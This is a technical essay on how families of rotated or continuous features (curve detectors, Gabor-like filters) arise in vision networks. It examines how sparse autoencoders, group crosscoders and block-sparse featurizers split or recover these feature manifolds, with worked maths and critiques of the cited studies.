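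Longon then replaced the outputs of these channels with their average values and enlarged the test photographs by various amounts. This reduced accuracy on enlarged photographs, relative to normal ones, more than doing the same to randomly chosen channels. The effect was consistent but small, so it supports a causal role for these channels, but most of ResNet18's tolerance for size could come from elsewhere. Longon also selected the channels using only optimised images, which can mislead about how a network handles photographs. Responses to real objects at several sizes would be a better test.

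### Oriented filters from the statistics of images

Augmentation and architecture can't fully explain families that appear in networks trained on upright photographs. The images themselves may also favour a set of rotated detectors. Olshausen and Field (1996) provided early evidence for this in *Emergence of Simple-Cell Receptive Field Properties by Learning a Sparse Code for Natural Images*. They trained a dictionary of patterns to rebuild small patches of natural scenes using only a few patterns at a time. This is the trade-off a sparse autoencoder makes, applied to pixels. The dictionary learned small striped patterns at many orientations, positions and scales, much like the Gabor filters in the first layers of image classifiers.

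Sparsity leads to copies because natural patches often contain an edge, which can have any angle or position. A code that may use only a few patterns per patch needs one close to each common edge, so its patterns spread across the range of angles and positions. PCA also rebuilds patches efficiently, but it doesn't limit how many patterns it combines. Its components are mostly waves that cover the whole patch, and it takes many of them to make one edge.

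Olshausen and Field's method learned oriented filters using a sparsity penalty and no category labels, while InceptionV1 learned similar filters from labels without that penalty. Similar results from such different objectives suggest that the images are an important common cause, though each method also favours certain solutions.

This explains the first layer better than the later ones. A dictionary for small greyscale patches has no hue families, and it doesn't explain why a later layer should have ten curve detectors at roughly equal intervals. The same reasoning might extend to curves, which occur at all angles in photographs because cups, wheels and animals have curved outlines on every side. Whole animals are mostly upright but face left and right about equally often. That would fit the pattern in InceptionV1, where rotated copies fade with depth and mirrored pairs become more common.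 But many training procedures also mirror photographs at random, so mirrored pairs alone can't show whether the scenes or the training procedure produced them.

### The Klein bottle

Carlsson, Ishkhanov and colleagues (2008), in *On the Local Behavior of Spaces of Natural Images*, studied the shape of the data directly. They took 3×3 patches of greyscale photographs, kept those with high contrast, and adjusted them to have the same average brightness and contrast. Each patch is then a point on a seven-dimensional sphere. The points were far from evenly spread. The densest regions lay near a two-dimensional surface, which the researchers modelled with simple patterns:

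p = cos φ × s² + sin φ × s

Here, s is the position across the patch in direction θ, and φ is the *phase*. At φ = 90°, brightness rises steadily from one side to the other, like a blurred edge. At φ = 0°, the patch looks like a dark line between bright sides, and at φ = 180°, like a bright line between dark sides.

As with the colour-contrast detectors, each pattern has two labels. Turning the direction by 180° replaces s with −s. This leaves s² alone and changes the sign of the other term, which is the same as changing φ to −φ:

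(θ, φ) = (θ + 180°, −φ)

For colour-contrast detectors, both angles shift by 180° and the labels form a torus. Here one angle shifts while the other reverses direction, so the labels form a Klein bottle. The same rule holds for striped filters that vary in orientation and phase, because looking at the stripes from the other side reverses the phase.

Carlsson and colleagues checked their model with *persistent homology*, a method that counts loops and holes in a set of points over a range of distances. The patches are densest along three loops on the Klein bottle. One loop contains edges at every angle, another contains vertical patterns at every phase, and the third contains horizontal patterns at every phase. Vertical and horizontal structure is common in many scenes and also lines up with the pixel grid, and either could contribute to the higher density. If a network placed its filters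 where the data are densest, it would have more filters at those two orientations than at others.

The Klein bottle describes which small patches are common in the data, but a network need not preserve its shape. A layer's activations also form a Klein bottle if the layer gives every point on the surface a different activation, but not if it ignores phase, as complex Gabor detectors largely do.

Gabrielsson and Carlsson (2019) looked for these shapes in learned weights in *Exposition and Interpretation of the Topology of Neural Networks*. They trained over a thousand convolutional networks and treated each small grid of weights as a point. A circle of rotating edges appeared repeatedly, in layers from the first to the thirteenth and at different stages of training. That circle is one of the densest loops in the image patches, but it is only part of the Klein bottle. A more complicated circle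 of edges, lines and other patterns appeared less often.

In a deep layer, an edge in the weights means that a unit compares an earlier unit's output on one side with its output on the other, so the unit doesn't necessarily detect edges. High-low frequency detectors have weights like this, with texture signals in place of brightness, so the recurring circle is consistent with oriented families well beyond the first layer. But Gabrielsson and Carlsson pooled grids of weights from many pairs of units. Their circle shows that all these orientations occur somewhere in a layer, but not that they occur for the same feature, as a family requires.

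Carlsson and colleagues' patches are also too small to show more than a slight bend, so their surface has no coordinate for the radius of a curve. A comparable study of curve families would need larger patches, or the outputs of an earlier layer instead of pixels. Researchers could test the influence of the data more directly by training the same classifier on photographs with one range of edge orientations filtered out. If image statistics determine which features a family contains, the curve detectors should have a gap at those orientations.

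## What sparse autoencoders do to a family

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can find family members that are spread over several units, but it has a fixed number of atoms to distribute. An extra curve atom may therefore represent a new feature or just a narrower slice of a ring that other atoms already cover.

### Curve features where no unit exists

For *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Liv Gorton trained SAEs on the network's first five layers. She took activation vectors from ten positions in each training photograph, favouring positions with strong activations because plain areas such as backgrounds produce mostly weak ones. In layer 3b she used only the 96 units of the 5×5 branch, where the known curve detectors are. Her dictionary for that branch had 768 atoms, eight times the number of units.

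When she repeated the earlier tests with drawn curves, some atoms responded much like the known curve detectors, and others filled several of the gaps between the detectors' orientations. The branch therefore uses combinations of units to distinguish curves at these orientations.

The SAEs also split some units that had mixed responses. One unit in 3b, which prefers boundaries with fur on one side, split into an atom for boundaries in general and another for fur boundaries at the same orientation. The double-curve detector 3b:359 split mainly into two ordinary curve detectors and a third atom that still responded to both curves. Gorton suspected that the third atom was a failure of the SAE, so she trained two more SAEs with heavier sparsity penalties. As the penalty increased, the double-curve atom's strongest activation fell and those of the two single-curve atoms rose. This supports her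 suspicion, and it also means that the features an SAE finds depend partly on its settings.

Gorton calls the work a very early report and presents chosen examples, not a systematic count. She had assumed that each feature would stay within one branch. But when she trained an SAE on the whole of 3b, none of its features lay entirely within the 5×5 branch, and she thought it likely that many were spread across several branches. The feature most concentrated in the 5×5 branch had about 80% of its positive weight there. Curve features were among the most concentrated, so the clean division between branches found for curve units holds for curve features only in a weaker form. The SAEs trained on single branches must therefore have missed some of what the layer represents.

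### A dictionary trained on rotated images

Those SAEs found more curve detectors, but a person still had to recognise them as a family. A *crosscoder* is a kind of SAE that rebuilds several related activation vectors at once, for example from different layers of a network. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, used vectors from transformed copies of the same image rather than from different layers.

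She rotated each photograph to 16 angles, 22.5° apart, and did the same with its mirror image, which makes 32 versions. She then followed each sampled position through all 32 versions and recorded the activation vector of layer 3b there. The model receives only x₀, the vector for the original photograph, and predicts all 32:

f = ReLU(W_e x₀ + b_e)
x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Training minimises the squared error of x̂ plus a sparsity penalty on f. Each atom is a column of W_d and consists of 32 blocks, one for each version of the image. For example, one block is what the atom contributes to the activation vector when the image has turned by 90°. A curve atom therefore contains 16 points along the path that activations follow as a curve rotates.

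Rotating the feature now just means shifting its blocks. To test whether atoms i and j are transformed copies of each other, Gorton takes the best match over all 32 rearrangements:

S_ij = max over g of cos(d_i, g·d_j)

Two ideal curve atoms whose preferred orientations are 45° apart score 1, because a shift of two blocks aligns them. If they are 36° apart, like the ten curve units, the best shift leaves them misaligned by 9°, so they score a little lower.

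When Gorton plotted the atoms with UMAP using this similarity, they formed clusters that largely matched the families Olah and colleagues had sorted by eye. One cluster of divot and corner detectors ran from angular shapes to curved ones. The atoms of an ordinary SAE also showed some structure within families, but the borders between families were much less clear.

That comparison isn't entirely fair to the ordinary SAE. Gorton used a similarity measure that ignores orientation for the crosscoder, but she used plain cosine similarity, which separates curves at different angles, for the SAE. The clearer borders could come partly from this difference in measures. To help settle this, one could record how each ordinary SAE feature responds to every rotated image, then compare those records under the same rearrangements. Gorton describes this approach and had worked on it before crosscoders existed,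 but she doesn't report results.

The blocks also show the symmetry of a single atom. Suppose the layer stores the orientation of a curve as (cos θ, sin θ). The cosine similarity between blocks m places apart is then cos(22.5° × m), which returns to 1 after 16 places, or 360°. A line looks the same after half a turn, so the layer would store it as (cos 2θ, sin 2θ), and the similarity would return to 1 after eight places, or 180°. In the trained model, Gorton found that curve atoms matched themselves only after 360°, while a line atom also matched itself after 180°. People had already assigned these symmetries by inspection, but Gorton calculated them. She shows the pattern for only three atoms, so we don't know how many others are this clear.

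A group crosscoder can connect only features that are related by the chosen transformations. Rotation, for example, would not connect centre-surround detectors for different hues, because it does not change an image's colours. Gorton suggests adding hue rotation or scaling to the method.

### How many atoms fit on a circle?

If the curve features form a ring, counting atoms is a poor way to count them. To see why, place n atoms evenly around a circle of radius 1 and allow only the nearest one to be active. For a point at an angle δ from that atom, the best coefficient is cos δ, and the squared error is sin² δ. If all angles are equally common, δ is spread evenly between −π/n and π/n. The mean squared error is therefore

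(n/2π) ∫ sin² δ dδ = 1/2 − (n/4π) sin(2π/n)

This error shrinks roughly as 3.3/n², so doubling the number of atoms cuts it to about a quarter. It never reaches zero.

If two neighbouring atoms can be active together, four atoms are enough to rebuild every point exactly. More atoms still lower an SAE's L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the coefficients. When n evenly spaced atoms are used and each point is rebuilt exactly from the two nearest, the average sum is (n/π) tan(π/n), which falls towards 1 as n grows.

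| Atoms on the circle | Mean squared error, one active | Average sum of coefficients, two active |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.18 | 1.27 |
| 10 | 0.032 | 1.03 |
| 20 | 0.008 | 1.01 |

More atoms help in both cases, although the circle has only one intrinsic dimension. The number of atoms an SAE places on the circle depends on the dictionary size, the sparsity penalty and how much else there is to represent. Researchers call it *feature splitting* when a larger dictionary replaces one atom with several narrower ones. Anthropic researchers wrote in an update on the Transformer Circuits Thread that they kept finding interpretable features but no clear evidence that these were the "true features" or that they had found them all. We would expect this if some of the features were slices of continuous manifolds.

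Gorton's new curve features still show that the network represents orientations at which no known unit peaks. But we can't infer from their number how many curve features InceptionV1 has. Training SAEs of several sizes could show whether the curve atoms settle at fixed orientations or keep dividing the ring more finely as the SAEs get larger.

### Common manifolds and rare features

An SAE has a limited number of atoms, so the ones it uses to split up a ring are unavailable for other features. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) asked whether an SAE might use up its atoms on common manifolds and miss rare features. On a simple circle, adding atoms kept reducing their SAEs' loss slightly until there were dozens.

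Their model treats training as a budget problem. Feature i is present in a fraction p_i of the data, and it receives n_i of the N atoms. If L_i(n_i) is the loss that remains when the feature is present, then

total loss = Σ p_i L_i(n_i), with Σ n_i = N

This assumes that each atom serves only one feature and that different features lie in perpendicular subspaces. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that real SAEs violate both assumptions.

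A discrete feature needs only one atom, so N atoms cover the N most common features. More atoms can keep reducing the loss on a manifold, however. Suppose that the loss on each feature falls as n^−β, where n is the number of atoms it has, and that the frequency p_i of the i-th most common feature falls as i^−(1+α). The number of features found then grows in proportion to N if β > α, but only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)) if β < α. In the second case, an ever larger share of the atoms goes to features that already have some.

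One manifold can be enough to cause this. In a simulation with α = 0.5, only the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were discrete. When β was much smaller than α, an SAE with 100 million atoms found only 3 million features. We can get about the same figure by comparing how much one more atom would reduce the loss on the manifold and on a new feature. Ignoring a shared constant, an atom added to the n already on the manifold reduces the loss by about βn^−(1+β), and the first atom for feature i reduces it by i^−1.5. With β = 0.05 and n = 97 million, the two are equal when i is about 2.9 million.

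Real manifolds may not behave like hollow spheres. Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05 for SAEs trained on hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, and these spheres could absorb at least 10,000 atoms. But when they let the points' distance from the centre vary between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped falling after about 2d atoms, where d is the number of dimensions the feature occupies. The SAEs had probably learned two atoms for each dimension, pointing in opposite directions, because coefficients can't be negative.

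Varying strength seems to matter because of how SAEs select atoms. An atom switches on when the input's component along some direction passes a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, an input of length 1 activates the atom only within about 26° of that direction, an input of length 2 activates it within about 63°, and an input of length 0.5 never activates it. An atom that covers a narrow slice of directions at one strength therefore covers a wide slice or none at another, which makes narrow slices less useful. Real features often vary in strength, and Michaud and colleagues consider this probably the best argument that manifolds don't cause the problem in practice.

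They couldn't determine whether real SAEs are in the harmful regime, because α and β are both unknown. They tried to estimate α from how often atoms fire in Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 language models. Sorted by frequency, the firing rates fell with exponents of 0.57 and 0.74, from which they inferred an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But the exponent in their formula is 1 + α, so those slopes would make α negative, and α can't be negative in their model. A more speculative estimate, based on how language models improve with size, puts α between 0.07 and 0.34. Both values are above the 0.05 measured on the hollow spheres, but below the β of any manifold whose loss levels off quickly.

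Michaud and colleagues also looked for crowded atoms directly. If many atoms share a low-dimensional manifold, neighbouring atoms should point in almost the same direction. They saw no large group of such atoms in the Gemma Scope SAEs, though some of these SAEs had between 10 and 100 atoms with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour. In the one SAE they examined closely, every such neighbour was dead, meaning it never fired in over 250 million tokens. Many of the surviving atoms fired on single digits or letters, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

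By contrast, in an SAE with 7,680 atoms on layer 3b of InceptionV1, a meaningful fraction of the atoms had a nearly identical neighbour. These atoms could be finely dividing a manifold, or they could simply be duplicates. An L1 penalty hardly discourages duplication, because splitting a coefficient of 1 between two identical atoms leaves the sum of the coefficients at 1.

The test can rule out atoms being packed very closely together, but it can't rule out a family being split into a moderate number of atoms. On a flat circle, neighbours among 20 evenly spaced atoms have a cosine similarity of 0.95, and at least 26 atoms are needed for it to exceed 0.97. Neighbours can be even less similar if the ring bends through many dimensions. In the earlier example of ten narrow tents, the detectors for neighbouring orientations are at right angles to each other.

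### Capture, shattering and dilution

In Michaud and colleagues' experiments, the atoms either divided a manifold into stretches or formed a basis for its subspace. Bhalla and colleagues define these two outcomes and a third by modeling an activation vector as a sum of points from a few manifolds.

Under *subspace capture*, a fixed group of atoms rebuilds every point on a manifold M to within a small error ε:

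‖x − Σ z_i(x) d_i‖ ≤ ε for every x on M, summing over the group

The group may contain at most k atoms, where k is the manifold's embedding dimension. In the ideal case, the whole group fires for every point, and only the coefficients change between points. The limit of k atoms is strict for an SAE because its coefficients can't be negative. A circle centred on the origin has an embedding dimension of two, but an SAE needs at least three atoms to reach every side of it.

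Under *shattering*, each atom covers its own stretch of the manifold, and activity passes from one atom to the next, as it does between curve units when a photograph rotates. The number of atoms depends on the size of the manifold and how finely the SAE divides it, not on k. *Dilution* also uses more than k atoms, but several partly redundant atoms fire at each point, and the set of active atoms changes gradually along the manifold. Bhalla and colleagues count both as forms of tiling.

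All three can give good reconstructions, so you can't tell from a low error which one an SAE has learned. They can also be hard to tell apart if a manifold has a high embedding dimension. Ten atoms along the axes of the ten narrow tents would together span the whole loop, but each would also cover one stretch of it, so they would come close to both capture and shattering. For wide tents, which have 89% of their variance in two dimensions, the difference is clear because four atoms could reconstruct most of what ten could.

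SAE atoms are directions, but a dictionary could instead consist of points, with coefficients that add up to 1. The points could lie on the manifold itself, but Bhalla and colleagues prove that this fails when several manifolds contribute to one activation vector. Each point then marks a particular combination of positions on all the active manifolds. Ten positions on each of two circles give 100 combinations to mark, while ten directions for each circle make only 20. They therefore concentrate on directions.

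### When an SAE is guaranteed to capture a manifold

Bhalla and colleagues' recovery theorem gives conditions under which capture is certain:

- The manifold lies in a flat k-dimensional subspace.
- The dictionary contains k atoms that span exactly this subspace.
- No two atoms in the dictionary are too similar. Their cosine similarity, ignoring its sign, must stay below 1/(2k − 1).
- The reconstruction error on the manifold is at most λ.

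The k atoms then rebuild the manifold with an error of the same order as λ. The third condition matters most, because it ensures that no other combination of atoms can rebuild the same points with as small a penalty. It quickly becomes stricter as k grows. For a flat circle, with k = 2, every pair of atoms in the dictionary must be at least 70.5° apart, including atoms for unrelated features. For a manifold that needs six dimensions, the minimum is almost 85°.

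The theorem assumes that the right k atoms already exist, so it doesn't predict that training will lead to capture. A dictionary that has divided a circle into ten slices breaks the third condition, because the atoms for neighbouring slices have a cosine similarity of 0.81. The solution with opposite pairs of atoms also breaks it, because the atoms in each pair have a cosine similarity of −1.

The proof also replaces the SAE's encoder with an idealised procedure, orthogonal matching pursuit, which repeatedly picks the atom that accounts for the most remaining error. Real encoders calculate all the coefficients in one step and may select different atoms. The theorem is most useful as a list of ways capture can fail, including by tiling a manifold.

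### Forty-eight known manifolds

To see what SAEs do in practice, Bhalla and colleagues built data from known manifolds. They used six versions of each of eight types (circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments). They placed these 48 manifolds in random subspaces of a 128-dimensional space and scaled them to the same average size so that none would dominate the loss. Each test vector was the sum of one point from each of four manifolds, plus a tiny amount of noise.

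They then trained SAEs with 512 atoms on two million of these sums. These were TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest coefficients and set the rest to zero, with k ranging from 3 to 25 across the SAEs. To score capture, the researchers picked the few atoms that best explained each manifold, discarded the others and measured how much of the manifold's variance the reconstruction retained.

When very few atoms were active, the SAE shattered manifolds, and unrelated manifolds shared atoms. When somewhat more were active, compact groups of atoms spanned individual manifolds. When many were active, redundant atoms fired at each point and became less specific, an effect called dilution. Capturing a manifold with a compact group of atoms therefore requires a suitable sparsity setting, and making an SAE sparser doesn't always make it easier to interpret.

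The best setting is less clear. The capture score peaked at about four active atoms, one for each manifold in the sum. But the manifolds have an average embedding dimension of about 2.6, so we would expect full capture of all four to need ten or eleven active atoms. The peak is therefore hard to interpret as full capture, although it shows that a few atoms accounted for more of each manifold there than at other settings.

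The test was also fairly easy. The embedding dimensions of all 48 manifolds add up to 126, just under the 128 available, so they narrowly miss Bhalla and colleagues' criterion for superposition. The random subspaces did overlap, which caused some interference, but a real layer may have to fit far more manifolds into each dimension. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* reports dilution in SAEs trained on real networks. One of these SAEs, trained on a language model, has separate atoms for cold weather and extreme heat at opposite ends of a temperature manifold.

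### Regrouping atoms by when they fire

If an SAE has divided a manifold among many atoms, it may be possible to regroup them afterwards. Bhalla and colleagues looked for such groups using the atoms' pattern of firing. Searching for atoms that point in similar directions can miss members of a group, because the atoms that capture a manifold can be perpendicular, and those for opposite sides of a ring can point in opposite directions.

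Simply counting how often two atoms fire together isn't enough, because an atom that fires on nearly everything will overlap with all the others, and two atoms may coincide only because both follow a third. The researchers therefore fitted an *Ising model*, which physicists first used to describe interacting magnets. Let s_i be +1 if atom i is active and −1 if it is not. The model gives each pattern of activity the probability

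p(s) ∝ exp(Σ J_ij s_i s_j + Σ h_i s_i)

The number h_i reflects how often atom i fires overall. The *coupling* J_ij measures how strongly atoms i and j are related after accounting for all the others, and it is zero if they are then independent.

For a dictionary of only two atoms, the coupling has a simple formula:

J = ¼ ln [P(both) × P(neither) / (P(only first) × P(only second))]

Suppose that each atom fires on 10% of inputs.

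| Fire together on | Coupling J | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 9% of inputs | 1.67 | They nearly always fire together, as in capture |
| 1% of inputs | 0 | They are independent |
| 0.1% of inputs | −0.63 | They avoid each other, as in shattering |

Strong couplings of either sign therefore suggest that atoms belong to the same manifold. Bhalla and colleagues ignored the sign when they clustered the atoms, then looked at the signs within each group. Mostly positive couplings indicate capture, mostly negative ones indicate shattering, and a mixture indicates dilution. They also used PCA to check whether each group's coefficients varied in only a few dimensions.

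On the synthetic data, the method recovered groups that matched the true manifolds. These groups alone were enough to reconstruct the shapes of all eight manifold types, even for SAEs outside the capture regime. The groups were clearest with roughly 8 to 16 active atoms. With fewer, atoms shared between manifolds blurred the groups, and with many more, single manifolds broke into fragments.

This is a success for a method that wasn't told which atoms belonged together. But it works least well under heavy dilution, and researchers do see dilution in real SAEs. Large dictionaries are also difficult. One with 32,768 atoms has more than 500 million pairs, and avoidance between rare atoms is hard to detect. If two unrelated atoms each fire on one input in 10,000, they should fire together only once in 100 million inputs, so never seeing them together is weak evidence of avoidance until the sample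 is much larger than that.

The Ising model may also be more complex than needed. In a small comparison on a language model, a simpler measure, how often one atom fires when another does, separated the known groups about as clearly. Bhalla and colleagues describe all regrouping as a workaround until dictionaries are built from whole geometric objects. To that end, Goodfire has since proposed block-sparse featurizers, which split activations into subspaces from the start.

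### Unstable dictionaries and single-atom steering

SAEs trained on the same activations often learn different atoms, and manifolds could be one reason. If ten atoms divide a perfect circle evenly, rotating them all by the same angle leaves the loss unchanged, so the data doesn't determine where the first atom should go. Two training runs could differ by up to 18°, half the distance between neighbours. At that offset, each atom in one run would have a cosine similarity of 0.95 with its closest match in the other. With four atoms, the similarity could be as low as 0.71.

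Bhalla and colleagues tested this on SAEs with different designs trained on one layer of a language model. The atoms' directions matched poorly across SAEs, as did their activity on random text, but the SAEs' activity matched well on inputs from a particular manifold. This supports the idea that the SAEs preserve the same shape and divide it differently. The match is not very surprising, because any SAE that rebuilds a manifold accurately has to preserve its geometry. The result also can't explain why atoms for discrete features are unstable.

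The angles of the curve detectors appear less arbitrary than they would be on a perfect circle. Several of Gorton's atoms closely matched existing units, which would be unlikely if the SAE had started at a random angle. A ring in a ReLU network can have corners, like the loop of narrow tents, and atoms may settle there. If so, a dictionary for InceptionV1 should be more reproducible near the ten units than between them. Researchers could test this by training the same SAE from several random starting points.

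Manifolds also complicate *steering*, in which a researcher adds a multiple of one atom to a network's activations to change its behaviour. Suppose the current state is at 0° on a circle of radius 1, and we want to move it to 90°. Adding a multiple s of the 90° atom gives the vector (1, s), at an angle of arctan(s). With s = 1, the state reaches only 45° and has a length of 1.41. With s = 5, it reaches 79° and has a length of 5.1. It never reaches 90°, and moves further from the circle as s grows. To stay on the circle, we have to reduce the component at 0° while increasing the one at 90°.

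Dilution can also hide the effect of removing an atom. If five atoms cover the same stretch of a manifold and one is removed, the other four can still represent most of what it did, so the output may hardly change. A researcher could wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use the feature.

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this geometry explains why steering with single atoms is often ineffective or brittle. The circle example makes this plausible, as does Goodfire's earlier simulated-car experiment, in which moving an activation off the curve produced garbled frames. A direct test would compare three ways of making the same change in a real network: adding one atom, adjusting its whole group, and moving along the measured manifold. If the geometry is the cause, the second and third should work much better than the first for continuous features, but all three should work about equally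 well for discrete ones.

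## Recovering a whole family as one subspace

In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel and colleagues change the dictionary itself so that one entry can hold a whole ring, which removes the need to regroup atoms. They call this model a *block-sparse featurizer* (BSF) and apply it to InceptionV1's curve detectors, the vision transformer DINOv3 and the image generator SDXL.

### How a block-sparse featurizer works

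An entry in an SAE's dictionary is one direction with one coefficient. An entry in a BSF's dictionary is a *block* of b directions with b coefficients:

x ≈ z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + … + z_G D_G

Here D_g is the list of directions in block g, and z_g is the list of their coefficients. For most blocks, all the coefficients are zero.

The encoder computes b coefficients for each block and then the block's norm, ‖z_g‖, the square root of the sum of their squares. In the simplest version, the BSF keeps all the coefficients in the k blocks with the largest norms and sets the rest to zero. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction.

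For example, suppose two blocks have the coefficients (0.6, −0.8) and (0.9, 0), and only one block may be active. Their norms are 1.0 and 0.9, so the BSF keeps the first block, even though the second contains the largest single coefficient. A method that kept the two coefficients largest in magnitude would keep −0.8 and 0.9, one from each block.

The norm of a block's coefficients shows how strongly a concept is present, as an SAE coefficient does. The individual coefficients also show where the activation lies on the concept's manifold. The axes inside a block are arbitrary, because rotating them changes neither the norm nor the reconstruction. Fel and colleagues therefore apply PCA to each block's contributions before plotting them.

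A BSF has no ReLU, so its coefficients can be negative. With a ReLU, a block of two perpendicular directions could represent points in only a quarter of its plane. For a circle centred on the origin, keeping only the positive parts of cos θ and sin θ would recover half the variance.

There are three versions. The *vanilla* BSF learns its encoder and decoder separately. The *Grassmannian* BSF uses the same directions for both, apart from an overall scale, and keeps the directions within a block perpendicular. The *group lasso* BSF doesn't fix the number of active blocks. It shrinks each block by a threshold t:

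z_g → max(0, 1 − t/‖z_g‖) × z_g

With t = 0.5, the block (0.6, −0.8) becomes (0.3, −0.4). It is weaker but points the same way, so it marks the same position on the ring. A block with a norm below 0.5 becomes zero.

### Why a few manifolds suggest a few blocks

The design follows from Bhalla and colleagues' model of an activation vector as a sum of points from a few manifolds. Suppose each manifold lies in its own b-dimensional flat subspace and the sum also includes Gaussian noise with variance σ². Each block is active with a small probability p, and when it is active, its coefficients are drawn uniformly from a ball of volume V.

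An inactive block then contributes ln(1 − p) to the log-probability of a code, and an active one contributes ln(p/V), wherever in the ball it lies. Switching a block on therefore costs a fixed amount. Adding the cost of reconstruction errors and multiplying by σ², Fel and colleagues show that the most probable code minimises

½‖x − Σ z_g D_g‖² + λ × (number of active blocks)

with λ = σ² ln[(1 − p)V/p].

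The penalty depends on the number of active blocks, so moving around a ring adds no penalty once its block is active. An SAE is penalized for each active atom, which favors covering each stretch of the ring with a single atom when only a few atoms can be active.

This argument shows that block sparsity suits the assumed data, but not that real activations fit the assumption. It also doesn't determine how large the penalty should be. The formula compares a probability with a density, so measuring activations in different units would change the effective penalty.

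### Earlier versions in vision science

Edward Adelson and James Bergen's energy model of visual cortex (1985) already grouped filters in this way. As Fel and colleagues describe it, the model sums the squared outputs of filters that share an orientation but differ in phase. Take two filters a quarter-cycle apart, whose outputs for stripes at phase φ are cos φ and sin φ. The sum of squares is

cos² φ + sin² φ = 1

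at every phase. The result signals that stripes of that orientation are present, whatever their exact position, like a complex cell in the visual cortex.

Independent subspace analysis, which Aapo Hyvärinen and Patrik Hoyer applied to natural images in 2000, learned such groups of filters from data. They fixed the group size in advance, and the groups acquired the phase invariance of complex cells. A block's norm corresponds to a complex cell's output, but a BSF also keeps the position within the group, which the older models discard.

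In *The Sparse Manifold Transform* (2018), Chen, Paiton and Olshausen kept an ordinary sparse dictionary and treated its atoms as landmarks on a manifold. For natural images, the atoms resemble Gabor filters, so the manifold has four dimensions, two for position and one each for orientation and scale. An edge that falls between landmarks activates several nearby atoms.

Their method then combines the coefficients a_t at time t using a learned matrix P, chosen so that natural videos trace paths that are as straight as possible:

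P a_t ≈ ½(P a_{t−1} + P a_{t+1})

Neighbouring atoms tend to take over from each other as an edge moves, so this method uses the videos to learn how the atoms fit together. It joins separate atoms after they have been learned, while a BSF is meant to avoid splitting the family into separate atoms.

In a demonstration on a flat disc with 300 landmarks, the method learned 21 smooth patterns, from simple slopes to finer ripples. Two slopes were enough to locate a single point, but locating four points at once also required finer patterns.

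### A test on known manifolds

Fel and colleagues first tested BSFs on artificial data with 128 features in a 128-dimensional space. Half were single directions, and half were curved manifolds such as circles, spheres and helices. Each of the 300,000 training vectors was the sum of points from four features.

This test was harder than Bhalla and colleagues' earlier one, in which the manifolds' embedding dimensions added up to slightly less than the number of dimensions available. Here they add up to about 237, nearly twice the number available, so the features are in superposition.

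For each feature, the researchers chose the block whose activity best predicted the feature's presence and measured how much of the feature's variance that block alone recovered. They gave the SAE as many atoms as the feature had embedding dimensions, so it could use two atoms for a circle. They also tested two recent methods with multidimensional units, SMixAE and MFA.

| Method | Share of variance recovered |
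|---|---|
| Ideal decoder that knows the true subspaces | 0.99 |
| The three BSFs | 0.93 to 0.97 |
| MFA, modified to add subspaces together | 0.88 |
| SMixAE, modified to select blocks and allow negative coefficients | 0.85 |
| SMixAE as published | 0.71 |
| SAE | about 0.53 |
| MFA as published | 0.38 |

MFA did badly because it assumes that each activation vector comes from one region. When two features are present, it averages them as if only one were responsible and it was uncertain which, instead of adding them. Both repairs bring the methods closer to block sparsity, which supports the claim that block sparsity matters more than the details of one design.

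The SAE's score measures how compactly it represents a manifold, not how much information it loses. If ten atoms divide a circle between them, any two will rebuild only part of it, even if all ten together rebuild it well. The data contained no noise and followed the BSFs' assumption exactly, so the test shows only that BSFs work when that assumption holds.

### One block for all the curves

InceptionV1 is a more useful test because researchers had already studied its curve features, both the ten units and the SAE atoms in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*.

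Fel and colleagues trained a Grassmannian BSF with 16-dimensional blocks and tested it on drawings of curves at every orientation. A single block stayed active throughout, and its contribution to the activation vector traced a closed loop as the curve rotated.

They then split the loop into *harmonics*. For each full turn of the loop, the activation circles ω times in the plane of harmonic ω. The first three harmonics accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the block's variance.

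These figures help show how many dimensions the ring of curves occupies, which the tuning curves and weights did not. Each harmonic needs at most two dimensions, so six dimensions are enough to capture 89% of the variance in this block. The ring needs more than the two dimensions of a flat circle, but far fewer than the layer has units.

Fel and colleagues conclude that the units and SAE atoms are fragments of a single curve manifold. Their result shows that one dictionary block can hold the whole family, and that the method can find this block without being given any information about orientation. The block is no more real than the units, though, because both describe largely the same path. A unit's response is one coordinate of the activation vector, so its tuning curve is the loop's projection onto that unit's axis.

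### Where the harmonics come from

In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun call the harmonics "symmetries the model has learned", but we would expect harmonics from any evenly spaced family of bump-shaped detectors.

Suppose that n detectors have the same symmetric tuning curve r, centred on evenly spaced orientations θ_k:

r_k(θ) = r(θ − θ_k)

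If all orientations are equally common, the covariance between two detectors depends only on the angle between their preferred orientations. Each row of the covariance matrix is therefore the row above shifted by one place. Such a matrix is called *circulant*, and its eigenvectors are waves sampled at the n orientations, cos(ωθ_k) and sin(ωθ_k). Principal components are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, so PCA on such a family returns Fourier modes.

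We can also see the loops directly by writing the tuning curve as a sum of waves:

r(φ) = c₀ + c₁ cos φ + c₂ cos 2φ + c₃ cos 3φ + …

Replacing φ with θ − θ_k and expanding each cosine gives

r_k(θ) = c₀ + Σ c_ω [cos(ωθ_k) cos(ωθ) + sin(ωθ_k) sin(ωθ)]

For each ω, the terms in θ_k define a fixed plane, and the terms in θ move the activation around a circle in that plane ω times. The share of variance in harmonic ω is

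c_ω² / (c₁² + c₂² + c₃² + …)

A tuning curve produces a single harmonic only if it is a constant plus one cosine wave. A narrower bump needs more waves, so it has more variance in the higher harmonics.

A simple example is a unit whose input follows a cosine and whose output passes through a ReLU:

max(0, cos φ) = 1/π + (1/2) cos φ + (2/3π) cos 2φ − (2/15π) cos 4φ + …

The squares of the first two wave coefficients are 0.25 and 0.045, and the remaining squares add up to about 0.002. The first two harmonics therefore account for 84% and 15% of the variance, although the example contains no second learned symmetry.

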